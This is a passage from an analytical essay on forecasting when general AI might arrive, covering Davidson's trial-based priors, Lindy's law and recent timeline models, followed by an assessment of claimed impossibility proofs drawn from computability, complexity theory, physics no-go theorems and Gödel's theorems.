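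In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson based the first-trial probability partly on biology. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, and considered the hypothesis that developers have a 50% chance of building general AI by the time they use that much computation. He also considered the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹ operations. His central estimate from this version was about 15%, or 13% after he varied the other inputs.

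Computation has grown faster than this version of the calculation assumed. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Davidson's central forecast for 2036, with $1 billion of spending and a hundredfold fall in computing prices, implies a training run about 20,000 times as large. In 2023, GPT-4 already used almost 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. Because the trials are percentage increases in computation, about two fifths of those he expected in 16 years took place in three. GPT-4 also used about 20 times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years. If GPT-4 wasn't general AI, this is evidence against the idea that a human lifetime's worth of computation is enough.

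Davidson gave an initial weight of 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to general AI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the assumptions that made 64 years of failure more surprising. This gave an overall probability of 8% that general AI would arrive by 2036, and about 20% that it would arrive by 2100. For his lowest estimate for 2036, 1%, he used a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignored computation and gave impossibility an initial weight of 20%. For his highest, 18%, he used a first-trial probability of 1/100 and put most of the weight on trials starting in 2000. He also calculated that if general AI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

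### Whether research is a series of trials

In the simplest version of the model, general AI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year. That can't be right, since researchers had to make other advances first. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, so he tested versions in which general AI needs several separate achievements, each with its own trials. He adjusted the first-trial probabilities to keep the chance of general AI in the first century at about 25%. The chance of general AI by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. Requiring more achievements makes early success less likely, and because the total for the century is fixed, later success becomes more likely.

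These versions assume only that something is still missing. A critic who knows that several things are missing can get a much lower figure. If one achievement remained in 2020, Laplace's rule would give a 20% chance of completing it by 2036. For two unrelated achievements, the chance of completing both would be 20% of 20%, or 4%, and for three it would be 0.8%. The same calculation gives a 22% chance of completing all three by 2120, so it is a better argument against general AI in the near future than against it this century.

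It also depends heavily on the achievements being unrelated. If they are, researchers can't learn from one achievement how hard the others will be, even after completing 997 out of 1,000. The abilities that critics of scaling consider missing, such as planning, learning from few examples and a good model of the world, probably aren't so separate. A machine that could better predict the results of its actions would probably also plan better.

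Davidson argues that a more realistic probability distribution would change his results by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same beliefs about how hard the problem is and how fast effort grows. He admits the argument isn't conclusive. A factor of two is small compared with the effect of the first-trial probability, which can change the results more than tenfold.

### What failure shows about impossibility

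People often cite the long history of failure as evidence that general AI is impossible. The framework can be used to calculate how strong this evidence is. If general AI is impossible, 64 years of failure were certain. If it is possible and the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of 64 years of failure was (N − 1)/(N + 63).

With N at 300, that chance is 299/363, or 82%. Failure was likely either way, so it proves little. A forecaster who began with a 10% probability that general AI is impossible should now have 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82), or about 12%. Under Laplace's rule the chance of 64 failures was only 1/65, and the same forecaster should go from 10% to about 88%. The results for other first-trial probabilities, again starting from 10%, are as follows:

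| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if general AI is possible | Probability that it is impossible, after 64 failures | Chance of general AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 15% | 7.6% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 47% | 9.5% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 88% | 2.4% |

How strongly past failure counts as evidence against general AI therefore depends on the first-trial probability. Someone who expected general AI within a few years now has good reason to conclude that something is fundamentally wrong with the project, while someone who expected it to take centuries has learned almost nothing. This is why Laplace's rule, which has the highest first-trial probability, gives a lower forecast for 2036 than a first-trial probability of 1/300 does. Davidson thinks such large shifts towards believing that general AI is impossible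 are implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

Past failures also can't show whether general AI is impossible or just extremely hard. If the first-trial probability were 1/10,000, the chance of 64 failures would be over 99%, compared with 100% if general AI were impossible. The 10% used in the calculation is an assumption that Davidson chose by intuition, influenced by the experts who consider general AI feasible and by the existence of the human brain. A sound argument for or against impossibility would change that figure far more than another decade without success.

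### Waiting for the next big idea

Some forecasters estimate when researchers will have the next important idea, rather than when they will build general AI. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander does this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the longer something has gone on, the longer it will probably continue. If t years have passed since the last idea of a given importance, the probability of waiting more than s further years for the next one is

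t/(t + s)

This equals 50% when s = t and 75% when s = t/3. The median wait is therefore t, and there is a 25% chance that the idea comes within t/3 years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander expects a comparable advance in nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and a little over five. He concludes that even people who think general AI needs such an advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

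The formula for Lindy's law is almost the same as Laplace's. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the probability of m more as (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m), and the difference between the two formulas disappears as the trials get shorter. So Lindy's law has the same weakness at the beginning. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which nobody should expect to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer.

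In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the law as a default for people who know nothing else. He imagines passing a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be a huge coincidence. If the sign said ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour would be likely. The reasoning is that a visitor arrives at a random point between two eruptions, so is as likely to be in the first half of the interval as in the second.

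In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule in *Nature* that gives a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott applied the rule to the human species, which is about 200,000 years old, and predicted that humans would survive for another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's rule ignores what people know about how long things last. For example, Gott was 46.3 years old on 27 May 1993, so his rule gave him a one in three chance of living past 139. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), also by Caves, argues that a random time of arrival doesn't justify a prediction about something whose age is known. Someone who visits many geysers may arrive in the first half of the interval between eruptions half the time. But once the visitor has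 read on a sign how long ago a geyser last erupted, the right prediction also depends on how common long and short intervals are.

This is a good objection to treating the formula as a law, but it is weaker as a criticism of Alexander, because nobody has a life table for ideas in AI. There is also good reason to expect something like Lindy's law here. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this effect arises even when the chance of an event never changes, as long as people are uncertain what the chance is. Suppose a field's yearly chance of producing a major idea is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance for the first year is 5.5%. After 20 years without a major idea, the lower rate is much more probable and the chance for the next year is only about 2.2%, so people have reason to expect a longer wait even though the field hasn't changed.

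The exact numbers are much less reliable than the general tendency. People often state Lindy's law in terms of averages, with the expected remaining time proportional to the present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that this version requires a distribution in which long waits are rarer than in Alexander's formula, where the average wait is infinite. With that distribution, if the average wait for an advance like the transformer were nine years, the median would be under four years, and there would be a 25% chance of one within 17 months. Alexander says he doesn't know what it means to assume the usual distribution for AI.

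The choice of starting idea matters even more. Starting from reasoning at answer time, which dates from 2024, gives a median of two years. Someone who applied the law in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next advance around 1985. By Alexander's dates, it came in 2010. The formula gives a wait that long a probability of 21%, so this case doesn't refute the formula, but it does show how wide the range of predictions is.

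Alexander also too readily assumes that an advance as important as the transformer would be the one that general AI needs. If only one in three such advances supplied what was missing, the 25% chance within three years would fall to about 8%.

Alexander answers two other objections. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones should take longer. He replies that fields also attract more researchers as they grow, which has usually kept the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. The other is that a new method takes time to develop. He replies that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger systems, and that a new method could use the computers they already have. He therefore regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

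A more cautious estimate, from the LessWrong discussion around *Foom and doom 1*, is based on the falling price of computation. A computation of 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 five years later, so researchers will be able to try many ideas at the scale of a brain. By this estimate, such reasons alone justify at most about a 25% probability of general AI within ten years. Alexander's formula gives a 53% chance of another advance like the transformer in the same period. The two figures are compatible if about half of such advances would lead to general AI.

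### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to forecast general AI by counting the ideas behind it. Its researchers compiled a timeline of the insights that led to current AI, going back to the Han dynasty in China. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* explains that the model assumes progress relies on accumulating insights, which the researchers define as fundamental advances that improve a machine without using more resources. They thought computation alone could not keep AI advancing because it was too expensive and limited.

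A forecast of this kind depends on how fast people find new insights and what share of the necessary ones they already have. Suppose they have found 100 so far and find two more each year. If those 100 are 80% of the total, 25 remain and general AI is about 12 years away. If they are half, it is 50 years away, and if they are a fifth, it is 200 years away. A historian can estimate the rate, but only someone who already knew how to build general AI could be sure of the share. Davidson designed his framework to avoid this kind of guess.

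Counting insights also treats them as more alike than they are. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer improved efficiency far more than most other changes did, so a list of 100 insights might contain only a few that made much difference. One advantage of the model over Davidson's is that each new insight brings the forecast date closer, whereas in his calendar version every year without general AI moves it further away.

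### Where these forecasts stand now

Epoch AI compared several of the older forecasts. Davidson's gave a 6% chance of general or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Cotra's model, which estimated the computation required by comparison with the brain and evolution, gave 8%, 47% and 78% for the same years. The two forecasts were almost the same for 2030 but differed by more than a factor of four for 2050. Cotra's model estimated how much computation would probably be enough, and developers were on course to reach those amounts. Davidson's framework has no such threshold. In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

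Some inputs from that time are badly out of date. To compare research with computation, Davidson used an OpenAI finding that better methods had cut the computation needed for an image test 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate across many benchmarks is about sixfold a year. Davidson has since turned to how quickly AI could improve once it does AI research itself, which his framework left out.

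Newer forecasts start from what AI can already do. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when an Automated Coder, a system that could take over the programming work of an AI company, will arrive. It starts with the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming, and assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4.

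The forecast depends heavily on which of these figures is right. Suppose that an Automated Coder would make programming nine times as fast, and that the extra speed doubles every six months. With an uplift of 2 today, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 8, which takes 18 months. With an uplift of 4 it takes about eight and a half months, and with 1.04 it takes almost four years. Researchers can measure the uplift more accurately than they have so far, which they can't do with the first-trial probability of general AI.

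## What an impossibility proof would have to show

Davidson gave 10% to the hypothesis that general AI is impossible because no argument had settled the matter. A valid proof would settle it, and nobody would then need to estimate how many ideas are missing or how fast people find them. But "general AI is impossible" is too vague to prove as it stands. Someone who wanted to prove it would have to do the following:

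- State exactly what a machine must do to count as a general AI. Otherwise there is nothing definite to prove, and a critic can always answer that they meant something else.
- Define the class of machines that the proof covers, because a result about one design leaves every other design open.
- Prove that no machine in the class meets the standard. Showing that most of them fail, or that nobody could recognise the ones that succeed, isn't enough.
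- Show that people do meet the standard. If they don't, the proof has found a limit that people share, and a machine with the same limit could still match them.
- Show that the task is hard in typical cases, at sizes that occur in practice, and even for someone who would accept an approximate answer. People solve problems of limited size and are often only roughly right, so a machine that did the same would qualify.
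- Use only premises that are true of the actual world.

An exact standard, a class of machines and a valid deduction would be enough for a theorem. The other conditions matter because general AI is something people might build and compare with themselves. For example, Wantzel proved that a compass and an unmarked straightedge can't divide every angle into three equal parts. The theorem is true, but a person who puts two marks on the straightedge can divide any angle this way, using a method that goes back to Archimedes.

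Many proven limits on machines don't rule out general AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty claims of impossibility, from Gödel's theorem to the difficulty of predicting an AI smarter than people. Not all of them have rigorous proofs, and some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable, so they evidently don't think anything on their list shows otherwise.

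### Why uncomputability is not enough

The most direct approach would be to find something that people can do and no Turing machine can, as the philosopher John Lucas and later Penrose tried with Gödel's theorem. But if the task has a limited length, a machine could in principle look up every answer in a table like Maudlin's.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge by looking up its replies in a list. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team could in principle list all those that read as a conversation in which one side's replies make sense. The team might write those replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the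 next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and used it to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Either way, the machine's table supplies the answers, and a definition based on performance requires only that.

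The argument also applies beyond typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Human senses also have limited precision, so rounding their input finely enough wouldn't change behaviour. A table could therefore cover everything a robot might see, hear and do in a lifetime.

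Like Maudlin's, these tables are far too large to build. If a message can have 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible messages, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block estimated that his machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. He answered that his argument only required the machine to be logically possible. A logically possible machine is also enough to defeat a proof based on uncomputability.

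One could try to avoid the table by requiring a machine to keep up a conversation of any length, but people can't do that either. As Block points out, no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One could instead consider an idealised person who never dies, gets bored or runs out of memory, but a proof that machines can't match this imaginary person wouldn't show that they fall short of real ones.

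Observation alone could not establish that people do something uncomputable. Suppose a mathematician looked at a million programs and said correctly, for each one, whether it would ever stop. A program that looked up the answers in a table with a million entries could do the same. To show that no program could match the mathematician's ability, someone would need a theory of how that ability works that covers cases nobody has tried.

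### How much time and memory a machine would need

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson assumes, generously, that two people might exchange up to 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table could list a reply for every such exchange, so he concludes that if machines can't pass a test of this kind, it must be because they would need too much time, memory or some other resource.

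According to Aaronson, a sceptic would have to claim that every program that passes the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the test's length. No program could then do much better than the giant table, and no computer in the observable universe could simulate a person. He sees no compelling evidence for this. The brain doesn't store 10⁴⁰⁰ answers in its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so it must work them out in some more compact way. The sceptic therefore has to explain why no computer could do the same with reasonable resources.

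The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. That would be compatible with the brain being an ordinary computer, but anyone making this argument would still have to explain how evolution found the brain.

Both claims would be very hard to prove. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that have an efficient algorithm. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, as with a Sudoku puzzle. Almost everyone in the field believes that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody had proved it by 2011, and mathematicians had shown that three broad families of proof techniques can't prove it. Aaronson therefore thought there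 was little hope of proving a much less precise claim about conversation. AI has since settled several old problems in mathematics, so it would be unwise to assume that such proofs will stay out of reach. But someone would first have to define conversation precisely enough to prove anything about it.

An impossibility proof needs a task that is easy for people and hard for every computer. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't provide one, because the problems that complexity theorists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people. Factoring a very large number is an example, and computers are much better at it than we are.

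Aaronson suggests looking at things people might be good at, such as writing poetry, that are unrelated to the hard problems in NP. No efficient program could then even recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing it would be a problem in NP. He also suggests that people might notice patterns that make special cases easy. For example, anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Standard logic-solving software, given the problem as a long formula, tries one arrangement after another and would need an exponential number of steps. Mathematicians have proved that whole classes of algorithms have this weakness.

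This result has the exact task, defined class of machines and better human performance that a sceptic wants, but a program outside that class can do the task by comparing 1,001 with 1,000. To prove impossibility, a sceptic would have to specify the patterns that people notice and prove that no efficient program could ever detect them.

The standard also has to specify which tools people may use. With pencil and paper, people can do calculations that are too long to do in their heads. Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer isn't. A fair comparison would give the machine whatever aids the person has.

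### What Chaitin's theorem blocks

Another resource is the length of the program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is probably about as long as the record. Since a table of a person's answers can be written as one long string, someone might hope to prove that no program short enough to build could reproduce it.

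A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin blocks most proofs of this kind. Every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic has a constant L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Brcic and Yampolskiy include the theorem among the limits on deduction.

To see why, suppose that a system could prove that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that goes through the system's proofs in order until it finds such a proof, and prints the string it concerns. The program would have to contain the rules of the system, a search procedure and the number one million. If all this took 10,000 bits, a 10,000-bit program would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. A consistent system can't contain such a proof.

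Yet almost all long strings are complex. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Mathematicians can prove this about strings in general, but not about any particular string much longer than L. For ordinary mathematics, L is probably small, because a program that checks proofs can be short. So nobody will prove from the usual axioms that a particular person's answers require, say, a program of a trillion bits.

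Arguments about program length alone also face a more direct objection. Suppose a short program could check whether a table of answers meets the standard for general AI. Another short program could then try every possible table until it found one that passed. If people meet the standard, such a table exists. A short program for general AI would therefore exist too, though it would take impractically long to run.

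Both arguments use programs that may run for an enormous time, so neither applies once there is a time limit. Aaronson mentions a version of Kolmogorov complexity that takes time and memory into account. Chaitin's theorem leaves open a proof that no program shorter than a certain length can produce a given set of answers within, say, an hour. In principle, anyone could check such a claim by running every such program for an hour. There are far too many programs of even up to 300 bits to run them all, so a useful proof would need a shortcut, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

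### Hard problems with easy cases

A proof that a task takes too much time has to cover the cases that come up in practice. Complexity theorists often prove worst-case results, which show only that some instances of a problem are hard. For example, suppose a host is seating guests at two tables, and each request is that at least one of three named guests sits at a particular table. Deciding whether the host can satisfy everyone is among the hardest problems in NP. But if each request names only two guests, a fast algorithm always finds the answer.

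In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) uses the same pair of problems, in their logical form, to criticise the Ingenia theorem, a claimed proof that a machine can't feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data. Proving that a general problem is hard doesn't show that a particular instance of it is hard. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example), and a learning method can have an inductive bias that suits this structure. An impossibility proof would therefore need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no feasible method could exploit its regularities.

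Results about how difficulty grows with problem size may also be irrelevant at realistic sizes. Aaronson gives the example of an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which counts as inefficient, and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which counts as efficient. When n is 1,000, the first takes about one step and the second takes 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰. The inefficient algorithm remains faster until n reaches about 31 trillion. The distinction usually works well in practice because such extreme cases are rare, but a proof about general AI would still need to give actual numbers for conversations and projects of human length.

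Approximate answers can be much easier to find too. No efficient algorithm is known for finding the shortest route through a large set of cities, but a fast algorithm from the 1970s always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that going through an extra city never shortens a journey. Such a route is good enough for a delivery company, and human planners rarely find the shortest one either.

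### What kind of impossibility sceptics claim

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments against language models into five kinds, according to what they imply about human-level language:

| Kind of claim | What it means | An argument of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Gödel's theorem limits what machines can reason about |
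| Intractable | A machine could produce it only with unrealistic resources | Working out what an action leaves unchanged takes too long |
| Unlearnable | An efficient program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | LeCun's argument that machines need a world model |
| Not representable | No language model could contain the necessary program | Language models are like simple tables of which words follow which |
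| Category error | Producing language isn't a matter of computation | Training on text alone can't teach meaning |

These claims cover different classes of machine. The claim that human-level language is uncomputable or intractable applies to every ordinary computer, while a limit on what language models can learn or represent leaves other designs open. In *Perceptrons*, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits only on what very simple networks can represent.

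Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are claims about learnability, even when they sound stronger. LeCun, for example, doesn't argue that a neural network couldn't contain a world model. Sufficiently large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether training on text would produce a world model. This seems right, and it means many of the arguments are best treated as predictions about training, which developers can test. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained only on text could. GPT-3 did so the same year, which disproved their claim.

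No performance could refute the category-error claim, so it is no argument against general AI as defined by what a machine can do.

Most of these arguments have no proof. Guerzhoy blames this partly on cognitive science, which doesn't yet describe human abilities precisely enough, and partly on the difference between worst cases and average cases. He expects that if anyone ever builds a human-level language system, it will be before anyone proves that one is possible.

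He also objects to sceptics who assume that P and NP differ. If the mind is physical, a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. He argues that if producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ.

This leaves out a third possibility, that evolution faced an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. But this doesn't help the sceptic either, because developers may face the same easy case. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations for evolution is far more than any training run so far has used, but tiny compared with 10⁴⁰⁰. Its one weakness as evidence is that it covers only the planet where intelligence did evolve, and there may have been a vast number where it didn't.

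### Impossibility proofs in physics

An impossibility proof about general AI would have to connect mathematics to the physical world, which physicists have tried to do many times. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that a set of physical assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions of a theory. At least one of the assumptions must then be given up, but it is often unclear which.

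The best-known failure is a proof that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1932. Quantum mechanics generally gives only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists suspected that each particle has further properties, called hidden variables, that determine the actual result. Von Neumann claimed to prove that no hidden-variable theory could agree with quantum mechanics.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace von Neumann's mistake to one of his four assumptions. He assumed that the average of a sum of quantities always equals the sum of their averages, even for quantities that can't be measured together. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule for the groups of particles it describes, but von Neumann also applied it to the smaller groups, picked out by their hidden variables, in which every result would be certain.

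Electron spin shows the problem with applying von Neumann's rule to individual particles. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either 1 or −1. In quantum mechanics, the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions is √2 times the spin along the direction halfway between them, so measuring the sum gives about 1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables fixed all three results for a single electron and von Neumann's rule applied to it, two numbers that are each 1 or −1 would have to add up to 1.41 or −1.41, but they can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. The rule only has to hold on average over many electrons, however. Nobody can measure both spins at once on the same electron, so there was no reason to expect their values to add up in each case.

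The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out this error in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables, the kind of theory von Neumann was thought to have ruled out. Two physicists nevertheless wrote in 1963 that von Neumann's proof had given "an early and rather decisive answer". Most physicists learned of the mistake only after John Bell rediscovered it in a 1966 paper.

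Von Neumann still has defenders. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) argues that he never claimed to exclude all hidden variables, only those that fit into the framework of quantum mechanics. Some defenders also regard the rule about sums as a definition, which can't be false. Mermin and Schack answer that another of his assumptions already defines these sums, so he could have dropped the rule for hidden variables without damaging quantum mechanics. If his defenders are right, the theorem was sound, but its readers did just as much harm by drawing a much stronger conclusion than it supported.

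Sometimes the faulty assumption is in the mathematics itself. In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher Radin Dardashti describes how Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that the symmetries of space and time can't combine, except trivially, with the symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. Research on the subject then largely stopped. In the early 1970s, three groups with other aims combined the two kinds of symmetry and so discovered supersymmetry. None of their original papers mentioned the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had assumed that symmetries form a certain kind of algebra, but the three groups used a more general kind, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s.

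Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are, at first, better understood as "go theorems", because they list the assumptions that rule out a goal, and researchers can then try changing those assumptions. This is good advice for physicists, who can rarely be sure that they have chosen the right mathematics. The advice applies less to the definition of a Turing machine, which agrees with the other definitions of computability from the 1930s. In a proof about general AI, the definition of intelligence and the premises about people would be much easier to doubt.

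Whether an impossibility proof matters also depends on the goal. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some no-go theorems don't constrain someone who only wants to build a machine that reproduces quantum statistics. For example, Bell proved that no theory of a certain kind, in which distant particles can't influence each other, matches all the predictions of quantum mechanics. But an ordinary computer can print the predicted results for two distant particles, because it can calculate both in the same place. Similarly, a proof that no machine can think as people do might not rule out machines that can do people's intellectual work.

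### The infinite choice barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth published what he presented as a formal proof that general AI is impossible. He defines general AI as an algorithmic system that can perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and argues that every such system runs into an "infinite choice barrier". His theorem concerns a program π that gives an answer π(x) to every problem x in an infinite set X. Φ(x) is the best answer, and a loss function measures how far the program's answer is from it. He claims that for every ε > 0 there is some x in X for which

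Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε

This would mean that every program makes errors of any size one cares to name.

The class of machines is clear enough, since it includes every program that always gives an answer. But the theorem requires a machine to come close to the best possible answer on every problem in an infinite set, while the definition requires it to do as well as people.

The deduction also fails. Schlereth relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He takes the property to be "always close to the best answer" and concludes that no program has it. But the theorem implies only that no program can always recognise which programs have the property, not that none do. For instance, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program adds whole numbers correctly, yet many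 programs do.

Rice's theorem applies only to non-trivial properties, which some programs have and others don't. If no program were always close to the best answer, the theorem wouldn't apply, because a program could settle every case by answering "no". Schlereth's use of the theorem therefore assumes that the kind of program he wants to rule out exists. This illustrates the point in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) that a deduction from wrong, ill-defined or circular assumptions gives no reason to accept its conclusion.

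The claim is true in some versions and false in others. If every x is a program and Φ(x) indicates whether that program ever stops, Turing's result implies that every π gets at least one answer wrong. But if the best answer is always "yes", a program that prints "yes" never makes an error. Schlereth requires the loss function to be "semantically non-trivial", but he would have to define this precisely to exclude such cases.

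He also does not show that people meet the standard. He thinks people can decide questions that no machine can compute, but he accepts that they may decide wrongly. A machine that may be wrong can decide those questions too, if only by guessing. And since his theorem requires only one bad x for each program and each size of error, the failures might all be on problems nobody would ever ask about.

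Schlereth also argues that a system with a finite set of symbols can't form a concept that those symbols don't already express, so a machine that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. But Einstein introduced relative time in 1905 using the German alphabet and mathematics that other physicists already knew. A finite set of symbols is enough to write infinitely many definitions. A program isn't limited to its initial rules either, because it can write another program with new rules and run it.

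His remaining argument is that learning from data is impossible when extreme values are so common that a quantity has no finite average, as he thinks happens in business and social life. Methods that depend on the average do fail in such cases, but a program can still estimate the median, the value that half of all cases fall below. The argument would also apply to an entrepreneur in such a market, who has to learn from the same data.

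## Whether Gödel's theorem shows that minds exceed machines

Schlereth didn't identify anything that people can do and machines can't. The best-known attempt to do so uses the incompleteness theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any machine that does arithmetic without contradicting itself, Gödel's method produces a statement that the machine can't prove. Some philosophers hold that a person can see that the statement is true. If they are right, no machine can do all the mathematics that people can.

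### How the theorems work

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems that include basic arithmetic. Call such a system F, and suppose it is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. A machine can print everything F proves, so a limit on F is also a limit on that machine.

Gödel began by turning statements into numbers. For example, if the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Its code could be 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a code too. The claim that F proves a certain formula then becomes a claim about whole numbers, and F can express that claim.

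He then constructed a statement about its own provability. He started with the formula "If you put the number n into formula number n, F does not prove the result." This formula has its own code, m. Putting m in place of n gives the sentence "If you put the number m into formula number m, F does not prove the result." The result of putting m into formula number m is this same sentence, called G. So G is true exactly if F doesn't prove it, and F can prove this equivalence.

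The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that F proved G. The proof would be a finite list of formulas, and F could confirm by arithmetic that the list is a proof. F would then also prove "F proves G", which is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
3. G is true exactly if F doesn't prove it, so if F is consistent, G is true.
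4. F can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which step 2 rules out. A consistent F therefore can't prove its own consistency.

Step 4 is the second incompleteness theorem. The first theorem states that some sentence is neither provable nor disprovable in F. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F doesn't disprove G, but in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found another sentence for which consistency is enough to show that F neither proves nor disproves it.

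The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against concluding that G is unprovable in any absolute sense. If someone adds G to F as an axiom, the new system proves it in one line, though the new system has its own Gödel sentence. The theorems also don't apply to every useful system. Alfred Tarski showed that axioms for Euclidean geometry can settle every question in its language, because that language can't express enough about whole numbers.

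### Turing's reply and Lucas's argument

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. A question-answering machine can be given a description of a machine and asked whether the machine described will ever answer "yes" to any question. For some descriptions, it will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free from such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine gets wrong doesn't show superiority over all machines, because another machine might answer it correctly.

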